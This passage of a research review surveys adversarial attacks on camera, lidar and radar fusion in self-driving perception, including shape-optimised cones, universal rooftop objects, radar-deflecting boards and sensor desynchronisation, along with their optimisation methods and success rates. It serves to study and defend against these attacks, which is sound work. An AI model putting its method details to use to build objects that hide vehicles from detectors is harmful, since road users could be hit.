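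AION can't reliably detect an equal delay in the camera and lidar streams, because the images and scans still match. Such an attack can be hard for AION to distinguish from a car standing still in an unchanging scene. Yet BEVFusion's accuracy fell furthest under this attack. Shahriar and colleagues suggest comparing the streams with motion sensors or other signals from the vehicle, but they leave that to future work.

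## Can one physical object fool several sensors at once?

If a single object could fool every sensor, an attacker would not need a separate attack on each, and fusion would be much less useful against physical attacks. Researchers published attacks using such objects for camera and lidar in 2021, and for camera, lidar and radar in 2024. The main success rates range from about 35% to 100%, but most of the tests added the object digitally to recorded data.

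### Why shape affects both camera and lidar

A sticker changes an object's colour but barely moves its lidar points. Lasers can add false lidar points, but when *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* appeared, nobody had studied whether lasers could also fool a car's camera-based detector. An attacker using both a sticker and a laser would have to keep the two attacks synchronised as the car approaches.

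Changing an object's shape affects both the lidar and the camera. Lidar measures where each laser pulse meets the surface, so moving part of the surface moves the points on it. The same change alters the object's outline and shading in the camera image. The brightness of a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface. Tilting a patch so that this angle goes from 30 to 50 degrees makes it about 26% darker with the same paint.

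If $S$ is the object's shape, the camera and lidar data are both functions of it:

$$x_C = R_C(S), \qquad x_L = R_L(S)$$

In the digital joint attack from the first section, the attacker picks the changes $\delta_C$ and $\delta_L$ separately. With a physical object, the attacker picks only $S$, and the laws of optics determine the camera and lidar data. The attacker therefore needs a single shape that fools both sensors, which is harder because a dent that hides the object from the lidar might make it easier for the camera to detect.

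### How MSF-ADV searches for a shape

Cao and colleagues' attack, MSF-ADV, starts with a digital model of an ordinary road object, such as a traffic cone, and moves points on its surface until the detectors miss the object. The altered cone looks slightly worn or damaged. The attack leaves the colours unchanged, because strange colours would attract attention and are hard to print accurately.

The search solves

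$$\min_{S'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,\mathcal{L}_a(t(S')) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(S', S)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(S', S) \le \varepsilon$$

$S$ is the original shape and $S'$ the altered one. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_a$, measures how confidently the system detects the object. The second, $\mathcal{L}_r$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look odd. The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps every part of the surface close to its original position. The average runs over random rotations and shifts $t$, so the shape also works when the car approaches from a slightly different position.

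An attacker can't calculate gradients through the hand-written rules that these late-fusion systems use. MSF-ADV therefore minimises the sum of the camera and lidar detectors' confidence scores. If neither detector reports the object, no merging rule can recover it.

The search tries about a thousand versions of the object, far too many to print and drive past, so software simulates what the sensors would record. One program traces the lidar's rays to the object's surface, and another draws the object into the camera image. Both programs use the same 3D model and the measured positions of the two sensors, which keeps the simulated image and point cloud consistent. The programs are also differentiable, meaning they can calculate how a small movement of the surface changes each pixel and lidar point.

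The next step is harder to differentiate. Many lidar detectors divide space into cells and calculate features for each cell, such as the number of points in it and their average height. Moving a point slightly usually leaves the counts unchanged, but moving it across a boundary changes the counts of two cells. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search.

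MSF-ADV replaces this yes-or-no test with a degree of membership. For cells with sides of length 1, and a point at distances $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ from a cell's centre along the three axes, the simplest version is

$$m = (1-a_1)(1-a_2)(1-a_3)$$

A point at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 lies well inside the cell, but its membership is only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. The formula assigns the rest to neighbouring cells, so the simulated features differ noticeably from the real ones. A better version replaces each factor $(1-a)$ with

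$$g(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 - \tanh\!\big(\mu\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)\Big]$$

This function is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside, and $\mu$ controls how steep the smooth transition is. In the example, the membership rises to about 1. The count for a cell is the sum of the memberships of all points, and similar formulas give its other features.

The approximation was essential. MSF-ADV hid a traffic cone in every scene, while a genetic algorithm, which tries many shapes without using gradients, hid it in only 9% despite running for longer. Random dents of similar size hid it in 8%.

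### Success rates and what they count

The experiments used detectors from two open driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, both of which use late fusion. For each type of object, Cao and colleagues chose 100 KITTI scenes in which the detectors always found the unaltered version. They counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and lidar detectors missed the altered version.

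| Lidar detector | Camera detector | Traffic cone | Bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLO v3 | – | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | – | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLO v3 | – | 100% | 97% |

This definition of success is strict. A system that accepts an object only when both sensors detect it would miss the cone if either detector did, so these rates are lower bounds for any late-fusion rule.

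The test was also easy for the attacker in that the software optimised a new shape for each scene. In a further test, the object appeared at a range of distances and small sideways offsets. Shapes optimised with random rotations and shifts succeeded about 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for shapes optimised without them. Stealthier shapes succeeded less often. Halving the permitted change in shape lowered the success rate for the cone from 100% to 93%, and halving it again lowered it to 76%.

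All these results assume white-box access. Toy cars optimised to fool one pair of detectors still fooled another pair about 75% of the time on average. The four pairs in the table combine only two lidar and two camera detectors, so most of these transfers changed only one detector in the pair. The 75% figure therefore probably overstates how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar system.

Simple defences helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate for the cone to 66% without making a normal cone harder to detect. Retraining YOLO v3 on examples that included altered benches cut the rate for benches from 100% to 69%. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could probably design a shape to get around it.

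### Printed objects and a simulated crash

Cao and colleagues tested the lidar half of the attack at full size. They drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar around a printed cube with an altered surface. An Apollo lidar detector found the cube in 1 of 108 scans, and an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. They lost access to the car before they could test the camera.

The test of both sensors together used a miniature road in the laboratory, with a small printed cone, a phone camera and a real lidar whose points were scaled up to full size. The camera and lidar detectors both missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, whereas at least one of them found the normal cone at 19. When the lidar detector was replaced with an older one that the shape had not been optimised against, both detectors missed the altered cone at 17 positions. But this second pair also missed the normal cone at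 four positions, so a fairer figure is that it missed the altered cone at 14 of the 16 positions where it found the normal one.

The miniature test shows that the effect persists when the object is printed and recorded by real sensors. It is weaker evidence that the attack would work on an actual road, because the attackers optimised the shape against images and scans of the same miniature scene.

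To test whether missing a cone leads to a crash, they ran Apollo 5.0 in a driving simulator. The car drove at 30 km/h along a single-lane road with a cone in the middle. It hit the cone in all 100 runs with the altered cone and stopped in front of it in all 100 runs with a normal one. According to the logs, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the fusion stage had no detections of it to merge.

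The 100 runs repeated one situation with small random differences in timing and path. They show that the result is reliable in that situation, but they don't test whether the car would crash on other roads. Cao and colleagues didn't test a complete self-driving car, citing cost and safety. They also didn't test learned fusion. A deep fusion network might detect an object from weak evidence in both sensors, even if neither detector would report it alone.

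### A rooftop object that hides any car

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, tested a deep fusion network with an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the car from the network. The object is universal, meaning the same one has to work on every car in a dataset instead of in a single scene. They optimised its shape and colours.

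The target is MMF, a detector that projects image features into 3D and combines them with lidar features. The optimisation lowers the confidence of boxes that overlap the host car and raises the confidence of boxes where there is no object. An attempt succeeds if it hides the car or creates at least one false detection. Tu and colleagues tested the attack on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset recorded by self-driving cars in North American cities.

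| Detector | Object optimised against | Success on KITTI | Success on XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | Nothing (random shape and colours) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar input | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera input | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and lidar | Both inputs | 34.7% | 49.8% |
| Lidar only | Lidar input | 33.2% | 32.6% |

Adding a camera made attacks on the lidar much less effective. On KITTI, an object optimised against lidar succeeded 33.2% of the time against the lidar-only detector and 10.1% against the fusion detector. But when the attacker could also choose the object's colours, the success rate against the fusion detector rose to 34.7%, so the camera gave no net protection. On XENITH, adding the camera made the detector easier to attack, raising the success rate from 32.6% to 49.8%. Attacking the image accounted for almost all of that success,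 since optimising the lidar input as well added only 0.2 points.

False detections were less common than hidden cars. The object optimised against both inputs caused false detections in 4.4% of attempts on KITTI and 11.8% on XENITH, compared with 2.0% and 4.2% for random objects. Some appeared far from the object on the car's roof, because things far apart in 3D can be close together in the image.

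A rooftop object 15 m away and a wall 60 m away may appear five pixels apart in a camera image. With a focal length of 700 pixels, that gap corresponds to about 43 cm at the wall. A network calculates each image feature from a neighbourhood of pixels, so the pattern on the object can also alter the features next to it. The system then attaches those features to real lidar points on the wall, and may detect a car there. Timing errors make such mix-ups more likely. The camera captures its image in an instant while the lidar is still rotating, so points measured slightly earlier or later are matched to the wrong pixels.

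The frustum attack exploits the same weakness in the opposite way. In that attack, false lidar points pick up genuine image features, while here genuine lidar points pick up false ones. (The mismatch may also explain why adversarial training, discussed in a later section, helped less against false detections than against hidden cars.)

Universal objects worked much less well on a dataset they were not optimised on. One optimised on KITTI succeeded 16.9% of the time on XENITH, and one optimised on XENITH succeeded 18.2% of the time on KITTI. These rates are still about twice those for random objects, even though the two datasets used different cameras and lidars. All the tests were digital, and the simulation left out shadows and reflective materials.

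### The same attack on cascaded and deep fusion

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) put a universal rooftop object on cars in KITTI in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, but compared two types of fusion. Frustum PointNet is a cascaded system, which here used YOLO v3 to find cars in the image. EPNet is a deep fusion network. Each detector had its own optimised object, and the success rate is the share of previously detected cars that the detector no longer found:

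| Object on the roof | Frustum PointNet (cascaded) | EPNet (deep) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey sphere | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| Optimised against lidar | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Optimised against camera | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Optimised against both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The main difference is that the lidar attack hardly affected EPNet, where an optimised shape did no better than a plain sphere. Besides its clean image features, EPNet probably benefits from proposing many boxes for each car, all of which an attacker would have to suppress.

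Frustum PointNet is so sensitive to unusual shapes that even the plain sphere made it fail on a quarter of the cars, so the optimisation accounts for only about ten of the 34 percentage points in its lidar result. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on lidar points from narrow regions that contained little besides the car, so it never learned to cope with objects on a car's roof.

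A car counted as "no longer found" if no predicted box overlapped the true box by more than 70%. Frustum PointNet treats every region it searches as containing a car, so it often still produced a box, but in the wrong place. With a looser overlap requirement, many of these cars counted as found again. Misplacing a car can still cause a crash, but it is a different failure from not detecting it.

The camera attack worked on both systems, for different reasons. The cascaded system doesn't search the lidar data for a car it failed to detect in the image. EPNet always processes the lidar points, but it combines them with the corrupted image features, as in the single-layer example earlier. In an earlier study, an attack with a rooftop object succeeded 32.3% of the time against PointRCNN, a similar detector that doesn't use a camera. The rate for EPNet was almost twice as high, at 63.2%, although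 the attacks were not identical.

In both columns of the table, the camera attack did more damage than the lidar attack, and attacking both sensors together did the most. Comparisons between the columns are less reliable, because the object used against EPNet could be larger and the single-sensor tests on Frustum PointNet added the object to only one sensor's data. The table therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of cascaded and deep fusion.

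### Adding radar

None of these objects targets radar, although Cao and colleagues point out that an object's shape may affect radar echoes too. To test how much radar helps, Zhu and colleagues put a rooftop object designed to fool camera and lidar on cars in 100 KITTI scenes, with simulated radar data. The camera detector's recall (the share of frames in which it found the car) fell to 0.01 and the lidar detector's to 0.51, but the radar's stayed at 1.00. A system that accepts a detection from any sensor therefore found every car in this test.

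Earlier attacks on radar transmitted false signals. In experiments, this required timing accurate to less than a nanosecond or a transmitter at a fixed angle and distance from the radar, which is impractical with moving cars. Zhu and colleagues instead use passive reflection, which needs no transmitter. Smooth metal reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light. A metal surface that blocks part of the path to a car and faces slightly away from the radar sends those waves elsewhere, which weakens the car's echo.

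Radar software discards echoes below a set threshold as noise, so an attack only has to weaken the car's echo to below that threshold. Lowering the threshold would make the car detectable again, but the software would also pick up reflections from trees, buildings and lamp posts, and the autonomous vehicle would brake for them.

The object is a flat board that combines this effect with two others. A printed pattern misleads the camera detector, and the board's surface reflects laser pulses, which adds points to the lidar data or blocks genuine ones. The board's position affects all three sensors, but its orientation strongly affects only radar, and its colour affects only the camera. This gives the attacker more freedom than MSF-ADV does, because changing the colour to fool the camera doesn't disturb the attack on the other two sensors.

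Adding radar had stopped an attack that was not designed to fool it, but it did not stop boards optimised for all three sensors. In the same 100 scenes, these boards reduced recall to 0.02 for lidar, 0.03 for the camera and 0.01 for radar, and the fused system found the target car in only 6% of cases.

### Results with a real car

Zhu and colleagues also tested the attack on the road. They drove a car with lidar, camera and radar towards a target car at two locations, while small drones held the boards in place. They again used the fusion rule most favourable to detection, under which the target car counted as detected if any one sensor detected it.

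| | Lidar | Camera | Radar | Any sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall without the attack (343 frames) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Recall during the attack (351 frames) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The attack succeeded in 90% of frames. The system detected the target in the other 10%, almost always when there was little distance left to brake. It never detected the target from more than 15 m away, and detected it in 5% of frames between 15 and 10 m and in 24% between 10 and 5 m.

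To estimate the consequences, the researchers fed the detections into Apollo's planning software. The planned path stopped 8 m short of the target car without the attack, but ended in a collision at both locations with it. These collisions happened only in the software, and the test car had a human driver. Tracking software may make the problem worse by treating a few scattered detections as false alarms.

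Recall changed little with speed or passing traffic. It stayed between 0.07 and 0.11 at speeds from 5 to 20 mph, and was 0.11 when another vehicle drove past. In a separate test with boards attached to the target car, recall was 0.06 for lidar, 0.01 for the camera and zero for radar.

This is the strongest physical evidence so far that one kind of object can defeat three sensors, because it comes from a full-size car with all three running. The evidence is narrow, though, because the main tests covered only two locations, and the attackers prepared the boards in advance for each, with full knowledge of the detectors. They needed only similar data recorded or simulated at the same place, not the victim's own sensor data.

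On the road they tested only late fusion. In the digital scenes, they also optimised boards separately against six deep and cascaded systems, and recall fell from 1.00 to between 0 and 0.10. BEVFusion, for instance, fell to 0.08. These systems combine different sets of sensors, and only one uses all three. (Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much each system depends on each sensor, which a later section covers.)

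### When the detector remembers the object

Most of the attacks above deal with one moment at a time, but many detectors also use earlier data. BEVFusion combines the current lidar scan with nine earlier ones, and DeepInteraction with ten. The software shifts the old points to allow for the car's own movement, so a stationary object collects points from several scans. An attack that changes only the current scan leaves the points from earlier scans unchanged.

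AdvMTO, the 2026 attack by Cui and colleagues on a traffic cone, includes this history. It represents the cone as thousands of small coloured discs, each with a position and a direction. The software uses the same discs to draw the camera image and calculate the lidar points. It keeps the cone fixed in the scene and calculates separate lidar points for each past scan, based on where the scanner was at the time. Changing the discs' colours affects only the image, while pushing some discs in or out changes the cone's shape and affects both sensors.

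An earlier section gave the results for colour alone. Adding changes of shape made a large difference to BEVFusion. The success rates below give the share of positions at which the detector's confidence in the cone fell below 0.3, out of those where it had found the unaltered cone:

| Attack | What it changes | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSF-ADV, adapted | Shape | 3.01% | 72.54% |
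| AdvMTO | Colour | 22.89% | 100% |
| AdvMTO | Shape | 60.24% | 33.80% |
| AdvMTO | Colour and shape | 80.72% | 100% |

MSF-ADV's 3.01% success rate on BEVFusion can't be compared directly with the rates above 90% reported in 2021. The original attack optimised a new shape for each scene and targeted late fusion. Cui and colleagues adapted it to produce one shape for all scenes, and set different limits on how far the surface could move. With shape changes alone, the adapted MSF-ADV still did more than twice as well as AdvMTO on DeepInteraction.

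The history of lidar scans affects how researchers should test attacks. When Cui and colleagues added the cone only to the current scan, BEVFusion's average confidence in a normal cone was 0.327, compared with 0.443 when they added it to the past scans too. Its confidence in the altered cone was almost the same in both cases, at 0.191 and 0.180. A test that left the cone out of the past scans would therefore have measured a drop in confidence of 0.136 instead of 0.263, because the detector's confidence in the normal cone was already lower.

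They also tested the camera-only BEVFormer, which keeps a memory of past frames. Its average confidence was 0.239 when the past frames showed a normal cone and only the current one showed the altered colours. When the past frames showed the altered colours too, average confidence was 0.103, although the current image was the same. Memory therefore gives some protection against a pattern that appears suddenly, but makes a pattern that has been in view for a while more effective.

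### Which sensor carries the attack

To find out which sensor's data made the attack succeed, Cui and colleagues took the cones with altered colour and shape and swapped the data one sensor at a time. For example, they paired the image of an altered cone with lidar data from a normal one. No real object could produce this combination, but it isolates the effect of each sensor's data.

| Image | Lidar | BEVFusion: confidence | BEVFusion: success | DeepInteraction: confidence | DeepInteraction: success |
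|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.443 | – | 0.543 | – |
| Altered | Normal | 0.372 | 24% | 0.049 | 100% |
| Normal | Altered | 0.241 | 64% | 0.366 | 28% |
| Altered | Altered | 0.180 | 82% | 0.017 | 100% |

(The 82% differs slightly from the 80.72% above because the two tests cover slightly different sets of positions.)

The altered image alone was enough to fool DeepInteraction at every position, so changing the lidar data as well added little. For BEVFusion, the lidar data mattered more than the image, but both contributed, and a cone that changed only one sensor's data would have failed much more often.

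These results are the reverse of what would be expected from the published accuracy scores. DeepInteraction gains less than one point of mAP from its cameras, yet the image accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. BEVFusion gains almost nine points but was more vulnerable through lidar.

The comparison depends on the particular cones. The software used gradients to adjust the colours step by step, but chose the shape from only 12 candidates, so a more thorough search might have found shapes that did more damage through lidar. Each detector also had its own cone, so the table doesn't show how the two would respond to the same one.

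These results also come from conditions that favoured the attacker. Cui and colleagues had full access to each detector and tested only one design of cone. They kept only the 181 of 450 possible positions where all three detectors found a normal cone. They inserted every cone digitally and have not built one, so it is unknown whether a real cone would reproduce the colours and lidar returns accurately enough for the attack to work.

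## Does it matter at which stage the sensors are fused?

BEVFusion and DeepInteraction both fuse learned features inside the network, yet the altered image of a traffic cone fooled BEVFusion at 24% of positions and DeepInteraction at all of them. The fusion stage therefore can't fully explain how a detector responds to an attack. But it determines where false data from one sensor first mix with clean data from another, so each design has its own weak point. Experiments have produced conflicting results about which design is safest, partly because researchers use the same names for different designs.

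### What each design predicts

Late fusion keeps the sensors' data separate the longest, so the outcome depends on how the system merges the two lists of detections. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) recommends using separate networks and fusing their outputs in post-processing if a jointly trained network can't cope with losing a sensor. However, this advice addresses missing data rather than false data.

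Deep fusion can combine weak evidence that late fusion would discard, but it combines false evidence in the same way. In most of the experiments below, early fusion was less vulnerable than deep fusion, although it would be expected to be more vulnerable because no part of its main network works on clean data alone.

A cascaded system misses whatever its first stage misses. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) excluded such systems from *Sensor Adversarial Traits* as "trivially vulnerable" to image attacks.

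Using one sensor to decide where to look for objects can also protect against false data from the other. Zhou and colleagues explain that camera–radar detectors commonly find candidate objects in the image and keep only the radar returns that match them. Adding false radar points equal to half the number of real ones lowered mAP by about 2% in the detector RADIANT and 7% in CRN, while heavy blur on the front camera lowered it by about a quarter in both. However, the false points weren't aimed at anything in the image. An attacker who placed them in the direction of a real car, as in the frustum attack on lidar, might get more of them through the filter.

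### One disagreement, two rules

A vehicle may brake for a fake object if it accepts anything that either sensor reports, and may miss a real one if it requires both sensors to agree. Confidence scores don't remove this trade-off.

Suppose the lidar detector reports a car with confidence 0.8, the camera detector gives it 0.1, and the system's threshold is 0.5. The car may be real, with a pattern on it that fools the camera detector, or there may be only false lidar points on an empty road. A rule that accepts a detection from either sensor keeps the car in both cases, and a rule that requires both sensors to agree rejects it in both.

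Any other rule that uses only these scores will also be wrong in one of the two cases. Averaging them gives 0.45, so the system would drop the real car along with the false one. Giving the lidar more weight would keep both.

The choice of rule also affects how often the system fails. As a hypothetical example, suppose each detector misses 10% of real cars and reports a car on 2% of empty stretches of road, and the detectors' errors are independent. Suppose also that an attack on the camera always fools the camera detector as intended.

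| Outcome | Either sensor | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a real car, no attack | 1% | 19% |
| Misses a real car, camera attacked to hide it | 10% | 100% |
| Reports a false car, no attack | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| Reports a false car, camera attacked to create it | 100% | 2% |

If the system accepts any object that either sensor detects, a camera attack that hides an object leaves the system no worse than a lidar-only one, but an attack that creates a fake object always works. Requiring both sensors to detect the object reverses this, and it misses almost a fifth of real cars even without an attack.

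*Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes a both-sensors rule in working software, the open-source driving system Autoware Universe. The software groups lidar points into clusters, projects each cluster into the camera image, and labels it as an object only if it overlaps a camera box closely enough. The camera can therefore reject a cluster, but it can't add an object that the lidar has missed.

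A simulated attack erased the lidar points of a parked car, using removal rates from physical tests on moving vehicles. The simulated vehicle hit the parked car in all five runs with lidar alone, and in all five with each of two camera–lidar configurations. One of these configurations used PointPainting, which had nothing to label once the lidar points were gone. Fusing the data earlier didn't help, because both configurations needed lidar points before they could report anything.

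Five collisions in five runs can't rule out a modest benefit from the camera, because a true collision rate of 55% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. The structural argument is stronger evidence than the count. A rule that accepts a detection from either sensor could have kept the detection of the parked car, though with a distance estimated from the image alone.

### The same detector with early and deep fusion

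Most comparisons use a different detector for each fusion stage, so any difference in robustness could have causes other than the stage. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) reduced this problem in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* by building four versions of one detector, YOLOv4, which draws 2D boxes around objects in an image.

Wang and colleagues gave an image detector lidar data by projecting the points into the camera's view and filling the gaps from the nearest point. This produced a map with a depth value for every pixel, and a second map recorded how far each pixel was from a real lidar point. The early-fusion version stacks these two maps with the three colour channels into a single five-channel image. The version they call "late", which this report calls deep fusion, has a separate feature extractor for each sensor and joins the features shortly before the layers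 that predict the bounding boxes. Of the other two versions, one uses only the image and the other only the lidar maps.

They trained all four from scratch on driving data from Waymo, since a network pretrained on photographs might have learned to neglect lidar. On clean data from 202 test scenes, the scores were:

| Version | mAP |
|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.361 |
| Deep fusion ("late") | 0.350 |
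| Image only | 0.322 |
| Lidar only | 0.238 |

The four main attacks were digital and white-box. Two altered the image, either all of it or only the pixels inside the boxes around cars, and two shifted lidar points, either across the whole scan or only on cars. Both fusion versions generally did better than the version that used only the attacked sensor. Early fusion did substantially better than deep fusion when the attack covered the whole image, but the difference was almost negligible in the other three attacks.

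After adversarial training on altered images, the early and deep fusion versions performed about equally well. The training made the deep version more robust to whole-image attacks but mostly weakened the early one, as a later section discusses.

This is the cleanest comparison of stages so far, but it supports only a limited claim. The early version's clear advantage appeared under an attack that can change every pixel, which is hard to achieve on a road. The deep version also has two feature extractors and the early version has only one, so the networks differ in size as well as in fusion stage.

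Fusion's success against lidar attacks is also less impressive than it sounds. The image-only version scores 0.322 whatever happens to the lidar, so a fusion network that made no use of lidar could still beat the lidar-only version under attack, but it would lose the benefit of its second sensor. Something like this may have happened on KITTI, where the early-fusion version was extremely robust to lidar attacks. Wang and colleagues suspect that it used lidar even less there than on the Waymo data.

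### Image attacks on AVOD

Park and colleagues argued that networks of this kind were not a fair test of fusion. They criticized an earlier paper by three of the same researchers for combining existing components, such as a YOLO model and a lidar feature extractor, instead of using a system designed for fusion. They chose AVOD, a deep fusion network for 3D detection, and reported its average precision as 71.88, compared with 60.3 for the earlier paper's model.

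The attack used full knowledge of the network and changed only the camera image. To hide an object, it repeatedly lowered the confidence of the strongest visible box around it. Detectors normally suppress overlapping boxes, so removing one can reveal another, which the attack then targeted too. It hid 94.17% of 10,920 vehicles that AVOD had detected before the attack. A separate attack to create false vehicles succeeded in 89.1% of attempts.

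The false vehicles were in places where the lidar had detected something, because Park and colleagues had first removed every candidate box that contained no lidar points. The attack could still get past this simple check of both sensors by using places that contained lidar points from something else.

They also designed a single patch to work on any vehicle. It hid 64.03% of them, while patches of random noise hid none.

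AVOD nevertheless relied mostly on lidar. When Park and colleagues paired the images from 600 scenes with lidar data from other scenes, AVOD still placed 91% of boxes correctly for the lidar scene. Creating a false vehicle also took more than four times as much image distortion as hiding a real one. The researchers call the image the network's "Achilles' heel" because an attacker can alter it to override the lidar data that the network mostly relies on.

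Changing the fusion method without moving it to another stage made a considerable difference. Park and colleagues tried a training loss and a fusion layer that Kim and Ghosh had developed to protect against noise in one sensor:

| Version of AVOD | Hiding attack | Creating attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 89% |
| New training loss | 87% | 81% |
| New loss and fusion layer | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

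The new fusion layer more than halved the success rate of the creating attack but was much less effective against the hiding attack. All three changes also lowered accuracy on clean data. Two networks that fuse at the same stage can therefore differ greatly in robustness, which a ranking of stages would not show.

### Four designs with one delayed sensor

Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, compared all four designs in 3D detection. They delayed one sensor's data by shifting frames in KITTI recordings of four traffic situations. The table gives the average recall over the four, where a detected box had to overlap the true one by more than 50%:

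| Detector | Design | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | Lidar 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | Early | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| EPNet | Deep | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| CLOCs | Late | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Frustum-ConvNet | Cascaded | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that early fusion is the most robust, because the network can use the redundancy in all the raw data. In late and cascaded systems, a single-sensor detector discards information before the fusion stage, so fusion can't make up for a bad input.

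This explanation is reasonable for Frustum-ConvNet, but it doesn't show that late fusion must fail. When only the camera is delayed, the lidar detections in a late-fusion system don't change, so a merging rule that kept them all would lose no recall. CLOCs therefore collapsed because of how it combines its detections, and another late-fusion system might do much better.

VirConv-L did surprisingly well. In the motorway recording, oncoming cars and the test vehicle were each travelling at about 100 km/h, so they came 11 m closer in 200 ms. A box based on the old lidar data would have missed such a car completely, yet the detector's recall there was still 0.66. It must have obtained many positions from current data, presumably the image. Testing a second early-fusion detector would show whether this ability comes from early fusion or from something specific to VirConv-L, the newest of the four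 detectors.

EPNet's results also depend heavily on the type of attack. It performed well when camera data arrived late but badly when lidar data did, so it appeared to depend more on lidar. In the study of rooftop objects described in the previous section, it appeared to depend more on the camera.

### Why the rankings conflict

Wang and colleagues and Finkenzeller and colleagues both report that early fusion beats late fusion, but they mean different things by "late". Finkenzeller and colleagues use the word for systems that process images and point clouds in entirely separate detection pipelines, as does *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). Wang and colleagues didn't test such a system. Other sources classify fusion designs differently. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, separates "cascaded semantic", "integrated semantic"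 and "feature-level" fusion, and lists all three as vulnerable to the frustum attack.

The detection task also affects the ranking. In the 2D task, the image-only version was much more accurate than the lidar-only one, so an image attack targeted the more accurate sensor. In 3D detection, lidar is usually more accurate, as the published scores for BEVFusion showed. A 2D test also largely misses errors in distance, such as those the frustum attack causes.

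Attack budgets are just as hard to compare. Wang and colleagues set a fixed limit on the change to each pixel or lidar point and measured how far mAP fell. Park and colleagues looked for the smallest change that worked and counted successes. Their 94% success rate against AVOD doesn't mean that it is less robust than a YOLO version whose mAP fell by half under a fixed limit. Even within one study, there is no obvious way to equate a shift of a lidar point in metres with a change in pixel brightness.

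Differences in clean accuracy also make detectors harder to compare. Suppose one detector falls from an mAP of 0.36 to 0.30 under attack and another from 0.24 to 0.22. The first is still more accurate, but it has lost 17% of its score and the second only 8%, so either could count as "more robust", depending on the measure. Higher clean accuracy doesn't necessarily make a detector more robust. Chandorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found recent lidar-only detectors as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as earlier ones, and want benchmarks to reward robustness as well as accuracy.

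Detectors also differ in ways unrelated to fusion, such as their image backbones. Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of distant road patches on deep-fusion detectors mainly to the image backbone. Researchers who compared one early-fusion detector with one deep-fusion detector could easily mistake a backbone effect for an effect of the fusion stage.

A fairer test would use the same attacks on several detectors of each design. The benchmark in *Unity is Strength?* (Jin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this than the studies above. It tests whether fusion improves robustness and how the fusion architecture affects it, using five types of lidar attack and six types of camera attack modelled on physical interference with the sensors. It covers seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor ones. But seven detectors spread over four designs would average fewer than two per design, so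 it would still be hard to separate the effect of the fusion stage from the effects of each network's other features. Yoshida and colleagues add that the benchmark measures only detection, not whether the vehicle would crash or brake suddenly.

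## Why do trained fusion networks rely on one sensor more than the others?

Fusion networks learn how much to use each sensor through joint training, in which one loss trains all the encoders together. The result is often a **dominant modality**, the one on which the output depends most. DeepInteraction is easier to fool through its images and BEVFusion through its lidar data, although nobody designed them that way. Most research on how one modality comes to dominate uses networks that classify videos, sounds or text. It explains the mechanism fairly well but doesn't let us predict which sensor will dominate in a particular car.

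### One input removes the error first

Take a network with one camera feature $a_C$, one lidar feature $a_L$ and a weight for each:

$$f = w_C\,a_C + w_L\,a_L$$

The correct output $y$ is 1 for a car and −1 for an empty road. Suppose the camera feature is 0.5 for a car and −0.5 for an empty road, and the lidar feature is 2 and −2. Either feature can produce the correct output on its own, with a weight of 2 for the camera or 0.5 for the lidar.

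Training reduces the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-f)^2$. With a learning rate $r$, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_C = r\,(y-f)\,a_C, \qquad \Delta w_L = r\,(y-f)\,a_L$$

Both updates contain the same error, $y-f$. The lidar weight grows four times as fast because its feature is four times as large. Both weights stop changing once the error reaches zero. Starting from zero, they settle at about 0.118 for the camera and 0.471 for the lidar, so the lidar supplies 94% of the output. With the camera alone, the error would shrink 17 times more slowly, and the camera weight would grow to 2.

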